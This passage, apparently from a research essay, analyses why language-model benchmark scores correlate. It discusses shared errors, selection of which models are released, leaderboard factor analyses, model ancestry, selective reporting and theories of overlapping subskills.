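Models that learn from the same sources may pick up the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Across 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, the average was 60%, against the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against an expected 13%.

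Sharing a developer raised agreement between models by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers and architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option more than 99% of the time, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

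Besides sharing training data, models may give the same wrong answers because some wrong options are tempting to anyone and some answer keys are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong, often with the same answer, and attributes some of that agreement to flaws in the test.

Question difficulty can also make models look more alike than they are. If two models are each right 70% of the time and their successes are unrelated, they will match on 58% of questions, with both right on 49% and both wrong on 9%. But suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of success for each model, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The models will then match on 82% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, or 66% overall, without any connection between them.

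*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) made this kind of correction to the data Kim and colleagues had used. Its formula has the same components as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applies to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Allowing for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement, and made it slightly negative for some pairs of models.

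This doesn't settle the matter, because the difficulty estimates come from the same models. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the analysis treats the affected questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed unconnected, but connections among them appeared as the researchers added models from other developers. The researchers also treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that attracts most models counts as difficult whether its wording or the training data causes the error.

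Even if shared data caused all the excess agreement on errors, that would not explain why benchmark scores correlate. Agreement on errors is measured between two models across many questions, while the correlation is measured between two benchmarks across many models, and either can be high without the other.

If three models score 40%, 60% and 80% on a mathematics test and the same on a history test, the correlation between the tests is 1. It is 1 whether the models choose their wrong answers at random or all choose the same wrong option on each question they miss. If the history scores are reversed, so that the best model at mathematics is the worst at history, the correlation becomes −1, but the models can still choose the same wrong options when they fail.

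In a small specialised study, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered questions about the features of 300 writing systems. They differed in accuracy but over- and underestimated the same features. Agreement between models may also be growing over time. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared models' judgements with those of human readers and found agreement of 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. This measures general agreement on questions without right answers, so it is even weaker evidence about benchmark scores.

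### Whether preparation can improve a model more broadly

The discussion so far has treated preparation for a test as separate from ability, but defenders of targeted training can reply that practice on benchmark-like tasks may teach skills that are useful elsewhere. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues offer a comparison that fits this reply. Before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, some runners had trained at altitude and were better prepared for the thin air. The organisers did not ban the practice, and athletes came to regard it as an excellent way to train.

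Equal fine-tuning can't show whether the reply is right, because the older models would catch up whether working through 600,000 mathematics problems taught them mathematics or made them familiar with the style of GSM8K. The results also depend on the fine-tuning data. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

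Wang and Heckel therefore developed a way to make models familiar with a test while teaching them as little as possible. They first reward the model for solving a single example with a known answer. The model then attempts the benchmark's questions repeatedly, and they reward whichever answer it gives most often, without checking whether it is correct. On one half of a mathematics benchmark, models did almost as well after practising only on the other half, so the gains did not depend on having seen those questions.

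They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. That lead almost disappeared after all the models went through the procedure, which suggests that most of the fine-tuning had brought out an ability the base model already had. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's outputs, kept a consistent lead, so some targeted training does seem to add ability that familiarity with the test can't explain.

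That lead was still on mathematics benchmarks, and the reply depends on gains in other subjects. The results on question format are one case against it, because whatever had made newer models better at multiple choice did not help them with the same questions in cloze form. Training in long chains of reasoning might transfer more widely than training in how to answer multiple-choice questions.

An experiment could show whether a given kind of targeted training raises a broad ability or only scores on the targeted benchmark. Researchers would train some copies of a base model on material that resembles a particular benchmark and the rest on the same amount of ordinary text, then make all the copies equally familiar with a range of unrelated tests. If the first group also did better on the unrelated tests, the training would have raised a broad ability, and developers who did more of it would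 have models that score higher on tests in general. If the first group did better only on the targeted benchmark, as Epoch AI's contingent hypothesis implies, targeted training could raise the correlations only when developers prepare for many tests at once.

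## Which models are built, released and tested

Benchmark tables cover only the models that people chose to build, release and test, which are not a random sample of the models that could exist. Developers who sell general-purpose assistants avoid glaring weaknesses, drop versions that turn out badly and publicise their best results. Other people upload thousands of variants of a few freely available models. These choices can each change the correlation between two benchmarks without changing what any model can do.

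### How the choice of models changes a correlation

Suppose that small models average 30 on each of two tests and large models average 70. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the two tests are unrelated. If a researcher pools equal numbers of both, the overall average is 50 and each group's average lies 20 points from it. The gap between the groups adds 20² = 400 to the variance of each test, on top of the 10² = 100 within the groups. It also adds 400 to the covariance, because the same models are high or low on both tests. The pooled correlation is

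r = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

There is no correlation among the large models alone or among the small ones alone. The correlation across all the models also depends on what share of them are large. If only one model in ten is large, the gap adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 40² = 144 instead of 400, and the correlation falls to 144/244, or 0.59. Each correlation is correct for its own mixture of models but does not apply to a different one.

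Release decisions work differently because they depend on the scores themselves. Suppose a developer has nine models, one for each combination of 30, 50 and 70 points in coding and history. The two abilities are independent, so their correlation is 0. If the developer releases only the models with a total of at least 100, the three weakest are excluded, and the correlation among the remaining six is −0.5. A model with 30 in coding is released only if it has 70 in history, so among the released models, weakness in one subject predicts strength in the other.

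A developer who wants an all-round product will also reject lopsided models, and this has the opposite effect:

| Models released | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 0 |
| Total of at least 100 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Scores less than 40 points apart | 7 | 0.5 |
| Both conditions | 4 | 0 |

Commercial selection therefore strengthens the correlations between benchmarks when it favors balanced models, but weakens them, sometimes severely, when it favors strong ones. A table limited to leading models can hide a strong positive manifold. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.7 among all models, for example, the tests are almost uncorrelated among the 10% of models with the highest total scores.

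### A correlation that changes sign

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a real case in which the choice of models reverses a correlation. It used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face ran the same six tests on open models that people submitted. The tests included MATH (hard mathematics) and MuSR (multi-step reasoning).

| Sample | Models | MATH–MuSR correlation | After adjusting for size |
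|---|---|---|---|
| Full leaderboard | 4,576 | about 0.5 | 0.32 (3,502 models of known size) |
| Curated subset | 188 | −0.635 | −0.625 |

The subset contained the models with public scores for each part of the six tests, and well-known models were overrepresented. In this subset, six of the 15 pairs of tests had clearly negative correlations. On the full leaderboard, all 15 pairs correlated positively, both before and after adjusting for size.

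Sha and Zhao call the reversal a Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship found within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. On their account, larger models do better on both tests, so a sample with a wide range of sizes shows a positive correlation. Among models of similar size, those better at MATH tend to be worse at MuSR. They conclude that the different mix of sizes in the two samples largely explains why the correlation changes sign.

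Judging by Sha and Zhao's own figures, size seems to explain little of the gap between the two samples' correlations. Adjusting for size only narrows it from about 1.14 to 0.95. The correlation was also positive in all seven parts of the full leaderboard that they examined separately, including some limited to a particular size range, but it was −0.68 among models with 14 to 35 billion parameters in the curated subset. They suggest that selection or styles of training must play a part in the subset.

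Selection for high scores is one possible explanation. If the 188 models had been exactly the 4% with the highest combined scores on the two tests, and scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 among all models would have become about −0.44 among those selected. Picking well-known models selects for high scores much less strictly, so something else probably contributed.

The mix of training styles in a sample may also affect how test scores correlate. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied the same leaderboard and separated each model's general level from its strength on particular tests. Models that used a chat template, which suggests they were trained to follow instructions, were relatively strong on the instruction-following test, slightly strong on MATH and relatively weak on MuSR. In a sample whose models differed mainly in this kind of training, MATH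 and MuSR scores would correlate negatively.

The correlations across the full leaderboard are harder to attribute to commercial selection. People could submit weak and lopsided models as well as good ones, and the correlations were still positive after the adjustment for size. But many submissions were variants of a few parent models, so they may still reflect the original developers' preference for all-round models.

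Sha and Zhao's main tool is a measure called effective dimensionality, which estimates how many separate directions the scores vary in:

ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here λ is the variance along each principal component. ED is 1 if a single component has all the variance, and 6 if six components share it equally. The leaderboard's six tests have an ED of 1.7. ED depends on the models as well as the tests. On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, cutting the sample from 153 models to 10 lowers ED from 29 to 7.

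A low ED does not by itself indicate a positive manifold, because the formula ignores the direction of a correlation. Two tests have an ED of 1.22 whether they correlate at 0.8 or at −0.8. Sha and Zhao also ranked the leaderboard's models by overall score and calculated ED for successive groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest, a rise they attribute to more varied approaches to training. But the models in each group have similar overall scores, so a model that does better on one test has to do worse on another. The ED values could therefore reflect trade-offs that the grouping created.

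### Six statistical structures for one leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues used 4,287 models' answers to individual questions. The six tests together have more than 20,000 questions, too many to analyse at once, so the researchers repeatedly drew small random sets and fitted six structures to each. The fit index in the table measures how well a structure reproduces the correlations between questions. A perfect fit is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

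| Structure | What it assumes | Fit index |
|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | Each benchmark measures its own ability, unrelated to the others | 0.34 |
| General factor | One factor accounts for everything the questions share | 0.76 |
| Hierarchical | A general factor acts on six benchmark abilities, which act on the answers | 0.80 |
| Correlated factors | Six benchmark abilities can correlate freely | 0.80 |
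| Bifactor | Each answer depends on a general factor and a separate factor for its benchmark | 0.84 |
| Correlated bifactor | As above, but the benchmark factors can correlate | 0.89 |

Independent factors fit very poorly, which confirms that the benchmarks share a great deal. Hardy and colleagues preferred the bifactor structure because it predicted held-back answers much better than the correlated version did (0.95 against 0.77, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5). But that comparison does little to support a general factor, because the structure with six unrelated abilities also reached 0.95.

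The bifactor structure fits well only compared with the others, and part of its advantage comes from its flexibility. Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, so that the benchmark factors no longer corresponded to anything real. The fit index fell only to 0.80, still higher than the 0.76 for a general factor alone.

Even a perfect fit would not identify a cause. In the pooled sample of small and large models, if a researcher added any number of tests with the same averages and spread, every pair would correlate at 0.8. A general factor with loadings of 0.89 would reproduce all those correlations exactly, but it would represent only whether a model was large or small. If questions from the same benchmark also had something extra in common, a bifactor structure would fit. Hardy and colleagues warn against treating their preferred structure as a description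 of what exists inside AI models, and add that bifactor models are known to exaggerate the general factor in human data.

They also divided the variation in benchmark scores by source. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%, contributors for 8.6%, architecture for 4.2% and type of tuning for 1.9%. Combinations of these factors accounted for most of the rest. A "contributor" is a Hugging Face account, subdivided by whether the model and its parent were still available. Differences in difficulty cannot affect correlations, and excluding them raises the contributors' share to about 15%. Some accounts may have better data, methods or parent models than others, but the analysis cannot separate these explanations.

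The study links about 40% of the variation to model size, but most of that comes from differences between benchmarks and between contributors in how much size helps. The average effect of size accounts for only 13.5%. The 40% figure also depends on the units, because its formula includes the square of the average log size. Counting parameters in millions instead of billions would change the result. The figure also overlaps with the contributors' share, and neither is a share of the correlations between benchmarks.

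### Close relatives among the models

Many leaderboard entries are fine-tuned versions of another model, or merges, which combine the weights of two or more other models. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) report that these make up about 60% of the 2,934 leaderboard models they studied.

One study tested how well a model's scores can be predicted from those of its relatives. One method averaged the results of a model's parents and other direct relatives. Across 200 models held out for testing, these predictions correlated at 0.52 with the actual scores. A neural network that used size, architecture and type of model reached only 0.26, and a more elaborate method that combined ancestry with patterns in past scores reached 0.58. The network's result is low for a method that uses model size, so part of the difference may be due to problems with the network itself.

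Models descended from the same base model resemble each other more on some benchmarks than on others. Among descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B, averaging the scores of a model's relatives predicted its MuSR score well (0.61) but its instruction-following score poorly (0.18). Tamura and colleagues infer that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following more than complex reasoning.

Ordinary margins of error assume that each model is independent evidence. If a leaderboard's 4,000 entries were really 20 unrelated models, each copied 200 times, two tests that happened to correlate at 0.3 among the 20 originals would also correlate at 0.3 among all 4,000 entries. For unrelated tests, the margin of error is roughly 2/√n, which gives ±0.03 for 4,000 models and ±0.45 for 20. A researcher who used n = 4,000 would report the correlation as firmly established, even though it could easily be chance.

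Real variants are not exact copies, but even if ancestry accounted for only half of the variation in each score, those 4,000 entries would provide about as much information on the correlation as 80 independent models, with a margin of ±0.22. The curated subset in *BenchScope* has the same problem. Sha and Zhao's 95% interval for MATH and MuSR, −0.71 to −0.54, would be wider if it allowed for shared parents among the 188 models.

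The three leaderboard studies are not independent of one another either. They all analysed the Open LLM Leaderboard, so a peculiarity of its models or its six tests would affect all of them.

### Results that developers leave out

Hugging Face ran the leaderboard's tests itself, which limited developers' ability to choose what to report. Tables compiled from developers' own announcements don't have this limit. According to *GardenBench* (2026), developers usually evaluate a new model on a set of specialised benchmarks and can publish the results for those on which it performs well.

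If developers publish only good scores, correlations between benchmarks tend to weaken. The models with published results on any two benchmarks will mostly be ones that did well on both, and a narrower range of scores usually lowers the correlation. Correlations could instead strengthen if some developers inflate their results on every benchmark and others do not.

Developers can also choose which version of a model to show. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, investigated Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A few large developers could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. That luck would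 not carry over to other benchmarks, so it would weaken the Arena's correlations with them.

Singh and colleagues also found that the site had removed 205 of 243 public models without notifying their developers, and that 64% of those were open. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had submitted its own models to the site.

Developers have similar freedom in choosing prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most models' reported scores were higher than their median scores across a range of plausible prompts. This need not be deliberate, because a developer may simply report the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

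The overall effect on benchmark tables is hard to measure because nobody outside the companies knows the missing scores. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) simulated the problem by hiding three-quarters of a set of known scores and ranking 30 models on the rest. The ranking's correlation with held-out results was 0.17 when scores were hidden at random, 0.11 when high scores were much more likely to stay visible, and 0.07 when low scores were much more likely to stay visible.

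*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tried to estimate the bias in published machine-learning results with a standard statistical correction. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate ran to its extreme limit, a sign that the method had failed. The other five estimates differed even in the direction of the bias. The correction requires a variable that affects whether researchers report a score but not the score itself. The paper suggests conference page limits or dataset release dates.

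Some evidence suggests that the problem is modest. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities separately from nine benchmarks that they classed as targets for developers and ten that they did not. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for benchmarks or reported scores strategically. But with so few benchmarks, the comparison could miss a moderate effect, and it excludes models whose results were never published.

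### Ways to get a better sample

The simplest way to reduce dependence among models is to keep one per family. Ilić and Gignac did something similar when they cut 3,862 models to 591. This brings the sample size closer to the number of independent models, but it discards most of the data, and the result may depend on which model the researcher keeps from each family.

Resampling by family uses all the models. The researcher draws whole families at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original sample, then calculates the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the correlation varies depending on which families are in the sample. The method works poorly with only a few families, and merged models are hard to assign because they can belong to several.

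Hardy and colleagues instead included contributors, the accounts that uploaded the models, in their statistical model to allow for similarities among models from the same account. After the researchers adjusted for size and tuning, contributors explained 3% of the variation in abilities. But contributors are only a rough substitute for families, because different accounts may fine-tune the same parent model and one account may upload descendants of several parents.

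These methods correct for related models in the sample, but they cannot add models that nobody built or released. To include such models, researchers would have to train a population of models themselves, with randomly chosen data and methods, and test all of them, including those with weak or uneven abilities.

It is unclear whether anyone has done this to study correlations between benchmarks. Sha and Zhao propose controlled training experiments as future work, while Hardy and colleagues and Tamura and colleagues relied on models that others had uploaded. The cost would probably restrict such a study to small models. The results would also depend on how widely its designers varied each ingredient. Drawing model sizes from a hundredfold range would probably produce stronger correlations than drawing them from a twofold range, for the same reason that pooling small and large models produced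 a correlation of 0.8.

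## Tasks that need the same subskills

Correlations between benchmarks depend on the tasks as well as on the models. Two benchmarks on different subjects may need some of the same subskills, and a model that is weak in a shared subskill will lose points on both. Thomson's sampling theory explains correlations between human mental tests in the same way.

Three invented tasks show how it could work:

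- **Mathematics:** A 240-litre tank is a quarter full. A pump adds 15 litres a minute and a leak loses 3. How long does the tank take to fill?
- **Coding:** Write a program that reads a hotel's arrivals and departures and finds the largest number of guests on any night.
- **Science:** A drug stops an animal cell from pumping out sodium. What happens to the cell's volume? (Sodium builds up inside, water follows it in, and the cell swells.)

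| Subskill | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning several steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking quantities as they change | Yes | Yes | |
| Arithmetic | Yes | | |
| Writing valid code | | Yes | |
| Recalling scientific facts | | | Yes |
| Reasoning about cause and effect | | | Yes |

Suppose models differ equally and independently in all seven subskills, and a model's score on each kind of task is the sum of its levels in the four subskills that kind of task needs. Mathematics and coding share three of their four subskills, so by Thomson's formula they correlate at 3/4 = 0.75. Science shares two subskills with each of them, so it correlates with each at 0.5. All the correlations are positive, although the models have no general ability.

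If every model reads instructions equally well, that row drops out of the calculation, and the correlations fall to 0.67 and 0.33. A subskill that used to separate good models from bad ones can therefore stop contributing to the correlations once all models have mastered it.

### Skills learned in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed something like Thomson's small processes for neural networks. Their quantization hypothesis makes three assumptions:

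- Predicting text requires many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and a model has either learned a given one or it hasn't.
- Some quanta reduce prediction errors more than others, and well-trained models learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which text requires each quantum follows a power law. The k-th most common is needed with a probability proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

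To derive a scaling law, Michaud and colleagues also assume that each prediction needs at most one quantum and that all quanta help equally when needed. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its remaining avoidable error is proportional to n^−α. If α is 0.4, the value in their toy experiment, a model must learn about 5.7 times as many quanta to halve that error. Larger networks have room for more quanta, and larger datasets contain enough examples to learn the rarer ones.

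The hypothesis implies that benchmarks can correlate even if they require no skills in common. Suppose a mathematics benchmark needs quanta 1, 4 and 7, and a history benchmark needs quanta 2, 5 and 8. A model that has learned the first three quanta has one of the three that each benchmark needs, a model with the first six has two, and a model with the first nine has all three. The benchmarks correlate perfectly across these models.

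The models differ in how many quanta they have learned, and this number acts as a common cause. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the hypothesis this way, treating the number of learned skills as a single hidden quantity that depends on both model size and the amount of distinct training text. Repeating the same text doesn't add new rare skills. The hypothesis therefore supports the compute explanation at least as much as it supports sampling theory. Overlap between tasks matters only when models depart from the common order, for instance because one developer trained on more code. That developer's model might learn a programming skill early and improve on every benchmark that needs it.

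In the toy experiment, small networks learned 500 subtasks of very unequal frequency. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 0s and 1s added up to an odd or even number. The networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, and roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text. For most words, prediction improved at several sizes instead of jumping at one. This could mean each prediction needs many quanta, or that learning is gradual and there are no quanta. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's correct predictions into groups that seemed to use the same parts of the network. In one group, the predictions continued a sequence of numbers. From the largest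 group to the smallest, size fell with a slope of −1.24, against a predicted −1.08, but the measurement was uncertain by at least 0.2.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that skills come in discrete quanta. They also treated quanta as independent, although some skills may build on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that researchers have to find the quanta after training and often can't say what skill they have found.

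Other theories explain the order of learning differently. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast error falls with more training steps, and proposes a "Domino" model as an alternative. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill, and evidence that models learn component tasks before composite ones. Tasks could therefore also overlap by sharing a prerequisite. If algebra and programming both build on the same earlier skill, a model that never learned that skill will be poor at both, even if no question tests the skill directly.

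### Tasks as combinations of skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) start from the idea that understanding a piece of text takes several skills at once. They represent this as a network that links each text to the skills needed to understand it. They assume that each text comes from drawing k skills at random and then writing something that requires all of them. They measure a language model's understanding of a text by its answers to fill-in-the-blank questions about it, and its competence in a skill by its success rate on texts that require that skill.

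As *What do Language Models Learn and When?* summarises the result, a fall in a model's overall prediction error implies that it has improved at individual skills and at combinations of them. The improvement is spread across skills because each text draws its skills at random. In a simplified case, there are 1,000 equally common skills, each text needs five, and a model fails whenever it lacks one of them. A model that lacks 100 of the skills will fail on 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of texts, while one that fails on only 1% of texts can lack only about two. Low overall error therefore leaves little room for widespread weakness, and models that differ greatly in overall error will differ in many skills at once.

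The random draws also make benchmarks overlap more than individual questions do. Two texts that each need five skills out of 1,000 will rarely share any. But a benchmark of 1,000 such texts will use more than 99% of the skills. If models differ equally and independently in every skill, and their scores add up the skills that each text needs, two such benchmarks should correlate at about 0.83. (The figure is below 1 because some skills come up more often in one benchmark than in the other.)

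Arora and Goyal's theory is close to Thomson's, and in it independent skills produce a strong general factor. But this depends on the benchmarks drawing on the same pool of skills. A chemistry benchmark and a poetry benchmark draw on different parts of the pool, so the correlation between them depends on how many of the skills they require are broad ones, such as following an argument. The theory doesn't specify the skills, so it can't be used to calculate the correlation between any two real benchmarks.

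### Rating what each question demands

One way to measure overlap is to rate real questions by what they demand. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 scales for this. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with three example questions for every level. A puzzle about where someone will look for an object moved while they were away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

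OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect.

Many benchmarks required abilities that their makers don't claim to test. One set of civil service exam questions is presented as a test of logical reasoning, but it also depends considerably on nearly every other ability measured except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. LiveBench's reasoning questions had a similar problem. Still, the benchmarks clearly differed in the abilities they required, and most required no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

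The demands also tended to occur together. Across the questions, the rating for forming concepts and abstractions correlated above 0.8 with two other ratings. The ratings for everyday and social science knowledge, however, often correlated negatively with the rating for quantitative reasoning. Because these correlations are across questions, they describe how benchmark makers write questions, not how abilities vary between models.

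Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 language models. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, using only questions whose other demands are no higher. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic, quantitative reasoning, picking out relevant information, and understanding other minds (although only about 300 questions tested the last). Since size and reasoning training affected different abilities, a single score for each model would leave out some of the differences between them.

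The ratings also predicted success on individual questions. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question. Each score in the table is the probability that a predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. A predictor that guessed at random would score 0.5.

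| Basis of the prediction | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model fine-tuned on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averages of numerical codes for words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On new benchmarks, the ratings kept much more of their accuracy than the word codes did, so they capture something that questions from different benchmarks have in common. The drop in their accuracy varied by model, from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1.

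These results don't establish that shared demands cause benchmarks to correlate. If models had only one ability and questions differed only in difficulty, harder questions would probably get higher ratings on many scales, and the ratings would still predict success very well. Consistent with this, most of the ratings correlated negatively with success, and six of the scales gave nearly the same accuracy as all of them. The predictions are also about which questions one model gets right, whereas a correlation between benchmarks depends on which models do better than others.

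### Links that remain after a general factor

If benchmarks share narrow subskills, some pairs of benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a general factor predicts. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, looked for such pairs in the scores of 3,792 models on the first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. A single general factor fitted the six benchmarks poorly. Federiakin improved the fit by adding links between pairs of benchmarks, starting with the link that helped most.

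The first was a negative link of −0.56 between HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid popular misconceptions. The second was a positive link of 0.40 between MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU and GSM8K both include mathematics problems, so a shared mathematical subskill is a natural explanation.

These figures are correlations between what the general factor leaves unexplained, and they make a smaller difference to the overall correlations:

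| Pair | Correlation from the general factor | Added by the link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU and GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| HellaSwag and TruthfulQA | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.46 |

(The first row's total reflects rounding.) Even for MMLU and GSM8K, the general factor accounts for most of the correlation, which limits how much a subskill specific to that pair can explain. It doesn't limit how much can be explained by subskills that all six benchmarks need, because their effect would be part of the general factor.

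The links on the leaderboard's second version were weaker and less stable. Federiakin analysed 1,543 models twice, with raw scores and with scores corrected for guessing. MATH and MMLU-Pro were linked only in the raw scores (0.21), and GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro only in the corrected scores (0.18). A link that reflects a real shared subskill should not depend on whether scores are corrected for guessing. Shared answer formats could also produce some of these links.

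### Withholding benchmarks from the same category

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tests overlap in a different way. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with more than three-quarters of the model-benchmark pairs missing a score. Their BenchPress method predicts a missing score from the model's general level, the benchmark's average and two further dimensions along which models and benchmarks vary. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points.

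They then hid groups of benchmarks to see which ones the predictions needed. If mathematics benchmarks correlate mainly because they share mathematical subskills, hiding all the other mathematics benchmarks should make a mathematics score harder to predict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran this test on 43 benchmarks from various categories and found no detectable change in error. (The p-values were 0.83 for percentage error and 0.73 for error in points, so chance alone would often produce differences at least as large.)

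Hiding every benchmark that correlated at 0.85 or more with the target did increase the prediction error (p < 0.001). This result is less informative about causes, because the predictions rely on correlations and get worse without the strongest ones, whatever produced them. Some of the correlations are also unreliable. A benchmark of professional work and one of web searching correlated at 0.99, but only five models had scores on both. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute that figure to the small group of leading models compared, and warn against concluding that the two tasks are alike.

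The result for categories counts against the idea that subject-specific subskills produce most of the correlations. It agrees with Epoch AI's finding that benchmarks from different categories correlate nearly as strongly as benchmarks from the same category. But broad subskills, such as planning and following instructions, could still explain the correlations, because the remaining benchmarks would measure those too.

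The test also has little power to detect narrow subskills. BenchPress has only two further dimensions, so it can't represent separate chemistry or geometry skills, and hiding the benchmarks that share one may barely worsen its predictions. Adding more dimensions to a similar method made its predictions worse. This may be because narrow subskills have small effects, or because the table is too sparse to estimate them.

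The strongest version of this explanation is that nearly all benchmarks need the same few broad subskills. This version is harder to distinguish from a common ability, because a single subskill that every benchmark needs, and in which models differ greatly, would be a common cause. The two explanations remain distinct if several broad subskills vary separately, as knowledge and reasoning seem to do in the models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

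### Choosing the subskills after the fact

The most serious objection to the overlap explanation is that someone who already knows the correlations can always find subskills to fit them. Any two tasks have enough similarities and differences that one could attribute a strong correlation to shared subskills or a weak correlation to different ones.

Federiakin found a positive link between GPQA and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, in both analyses of the newer leaderboard. Federiakin suggests that the link in the raw scores arises because expert knowledge requires a model to retain a lot of context, and that the link in the corrected scores arises because both benchmarks require several steps of reasoning. Both explanations are plausible, but Federiakin proposed them after seeing the results.

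Maimon and colleagues also named their eight factors after the fact, with help from two language models that were given the tasks with the highest loadings. One factor combined a test of summaries with a test of mathematics, and they called it "precision and fidelity". Two tests of whether one sentence follows from another ended up on different factors. They explained this by saying that one of the tests needs finer reasoning, though it would have been even easier to explain why both tests fell on the same factor if they had.

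Defenders of the overlap explanation can reply that demand ratings avoid this problem if researchers fix them before they look at the correlations. The scales that Zhou and colleagues used build on an earlier classification of abilities, and GPT-4o rated each question by its content. Such ratings could predict how strongly benchmarks correlate. Suppose researchers gave three benchmarks these ratings:

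| Benchmark | Quantitative reasoning | Logic | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Science | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| History | 0 | 1 | 4 |

As a rough model, assume that the three abilities vary equally and independently between models, and that each benchmark's score weights them by its ratings. The predicted correlation is

r = Σ_j d_1j d_2j / √(Σ_j d_1j² × Σ_j d_2j²)

where d_1j and d_2j are the two benchmarks' ratings on scale j. This gives 0.86 for science and history, 0.63 for mathematics and science, and 0.15 for mathematics and history. If mathematics and history turned out to correlate as strongly as science and history among models with similar training compute, overlap in these demands could not be the main reason. The ratings would also have to predict the correlations better than a single general factor does, since a general factor already predicts that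 every pair will correlate.

Even ratings fixed in advance may not measure separate demands, because a rater might give any difficult question high marks on many scales. Unrelated benchmarks would then appear to overlap. Researchers could check this by comparing questions that models fail equally often but that have different ratings. If the ratings measure real subskills, models with different strengths should succeed on different questions.

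## Fifty-six benchmarks compared by subject and answer format

Benchmarks on different subjects often use the same answer format. If some models are better than others at picking from lettered options, they will tend to do better on multiple-choice benchmarks in any subject. Psychologists use the term "common method variance" for score differences that come from the testing method rather than the ability tested.

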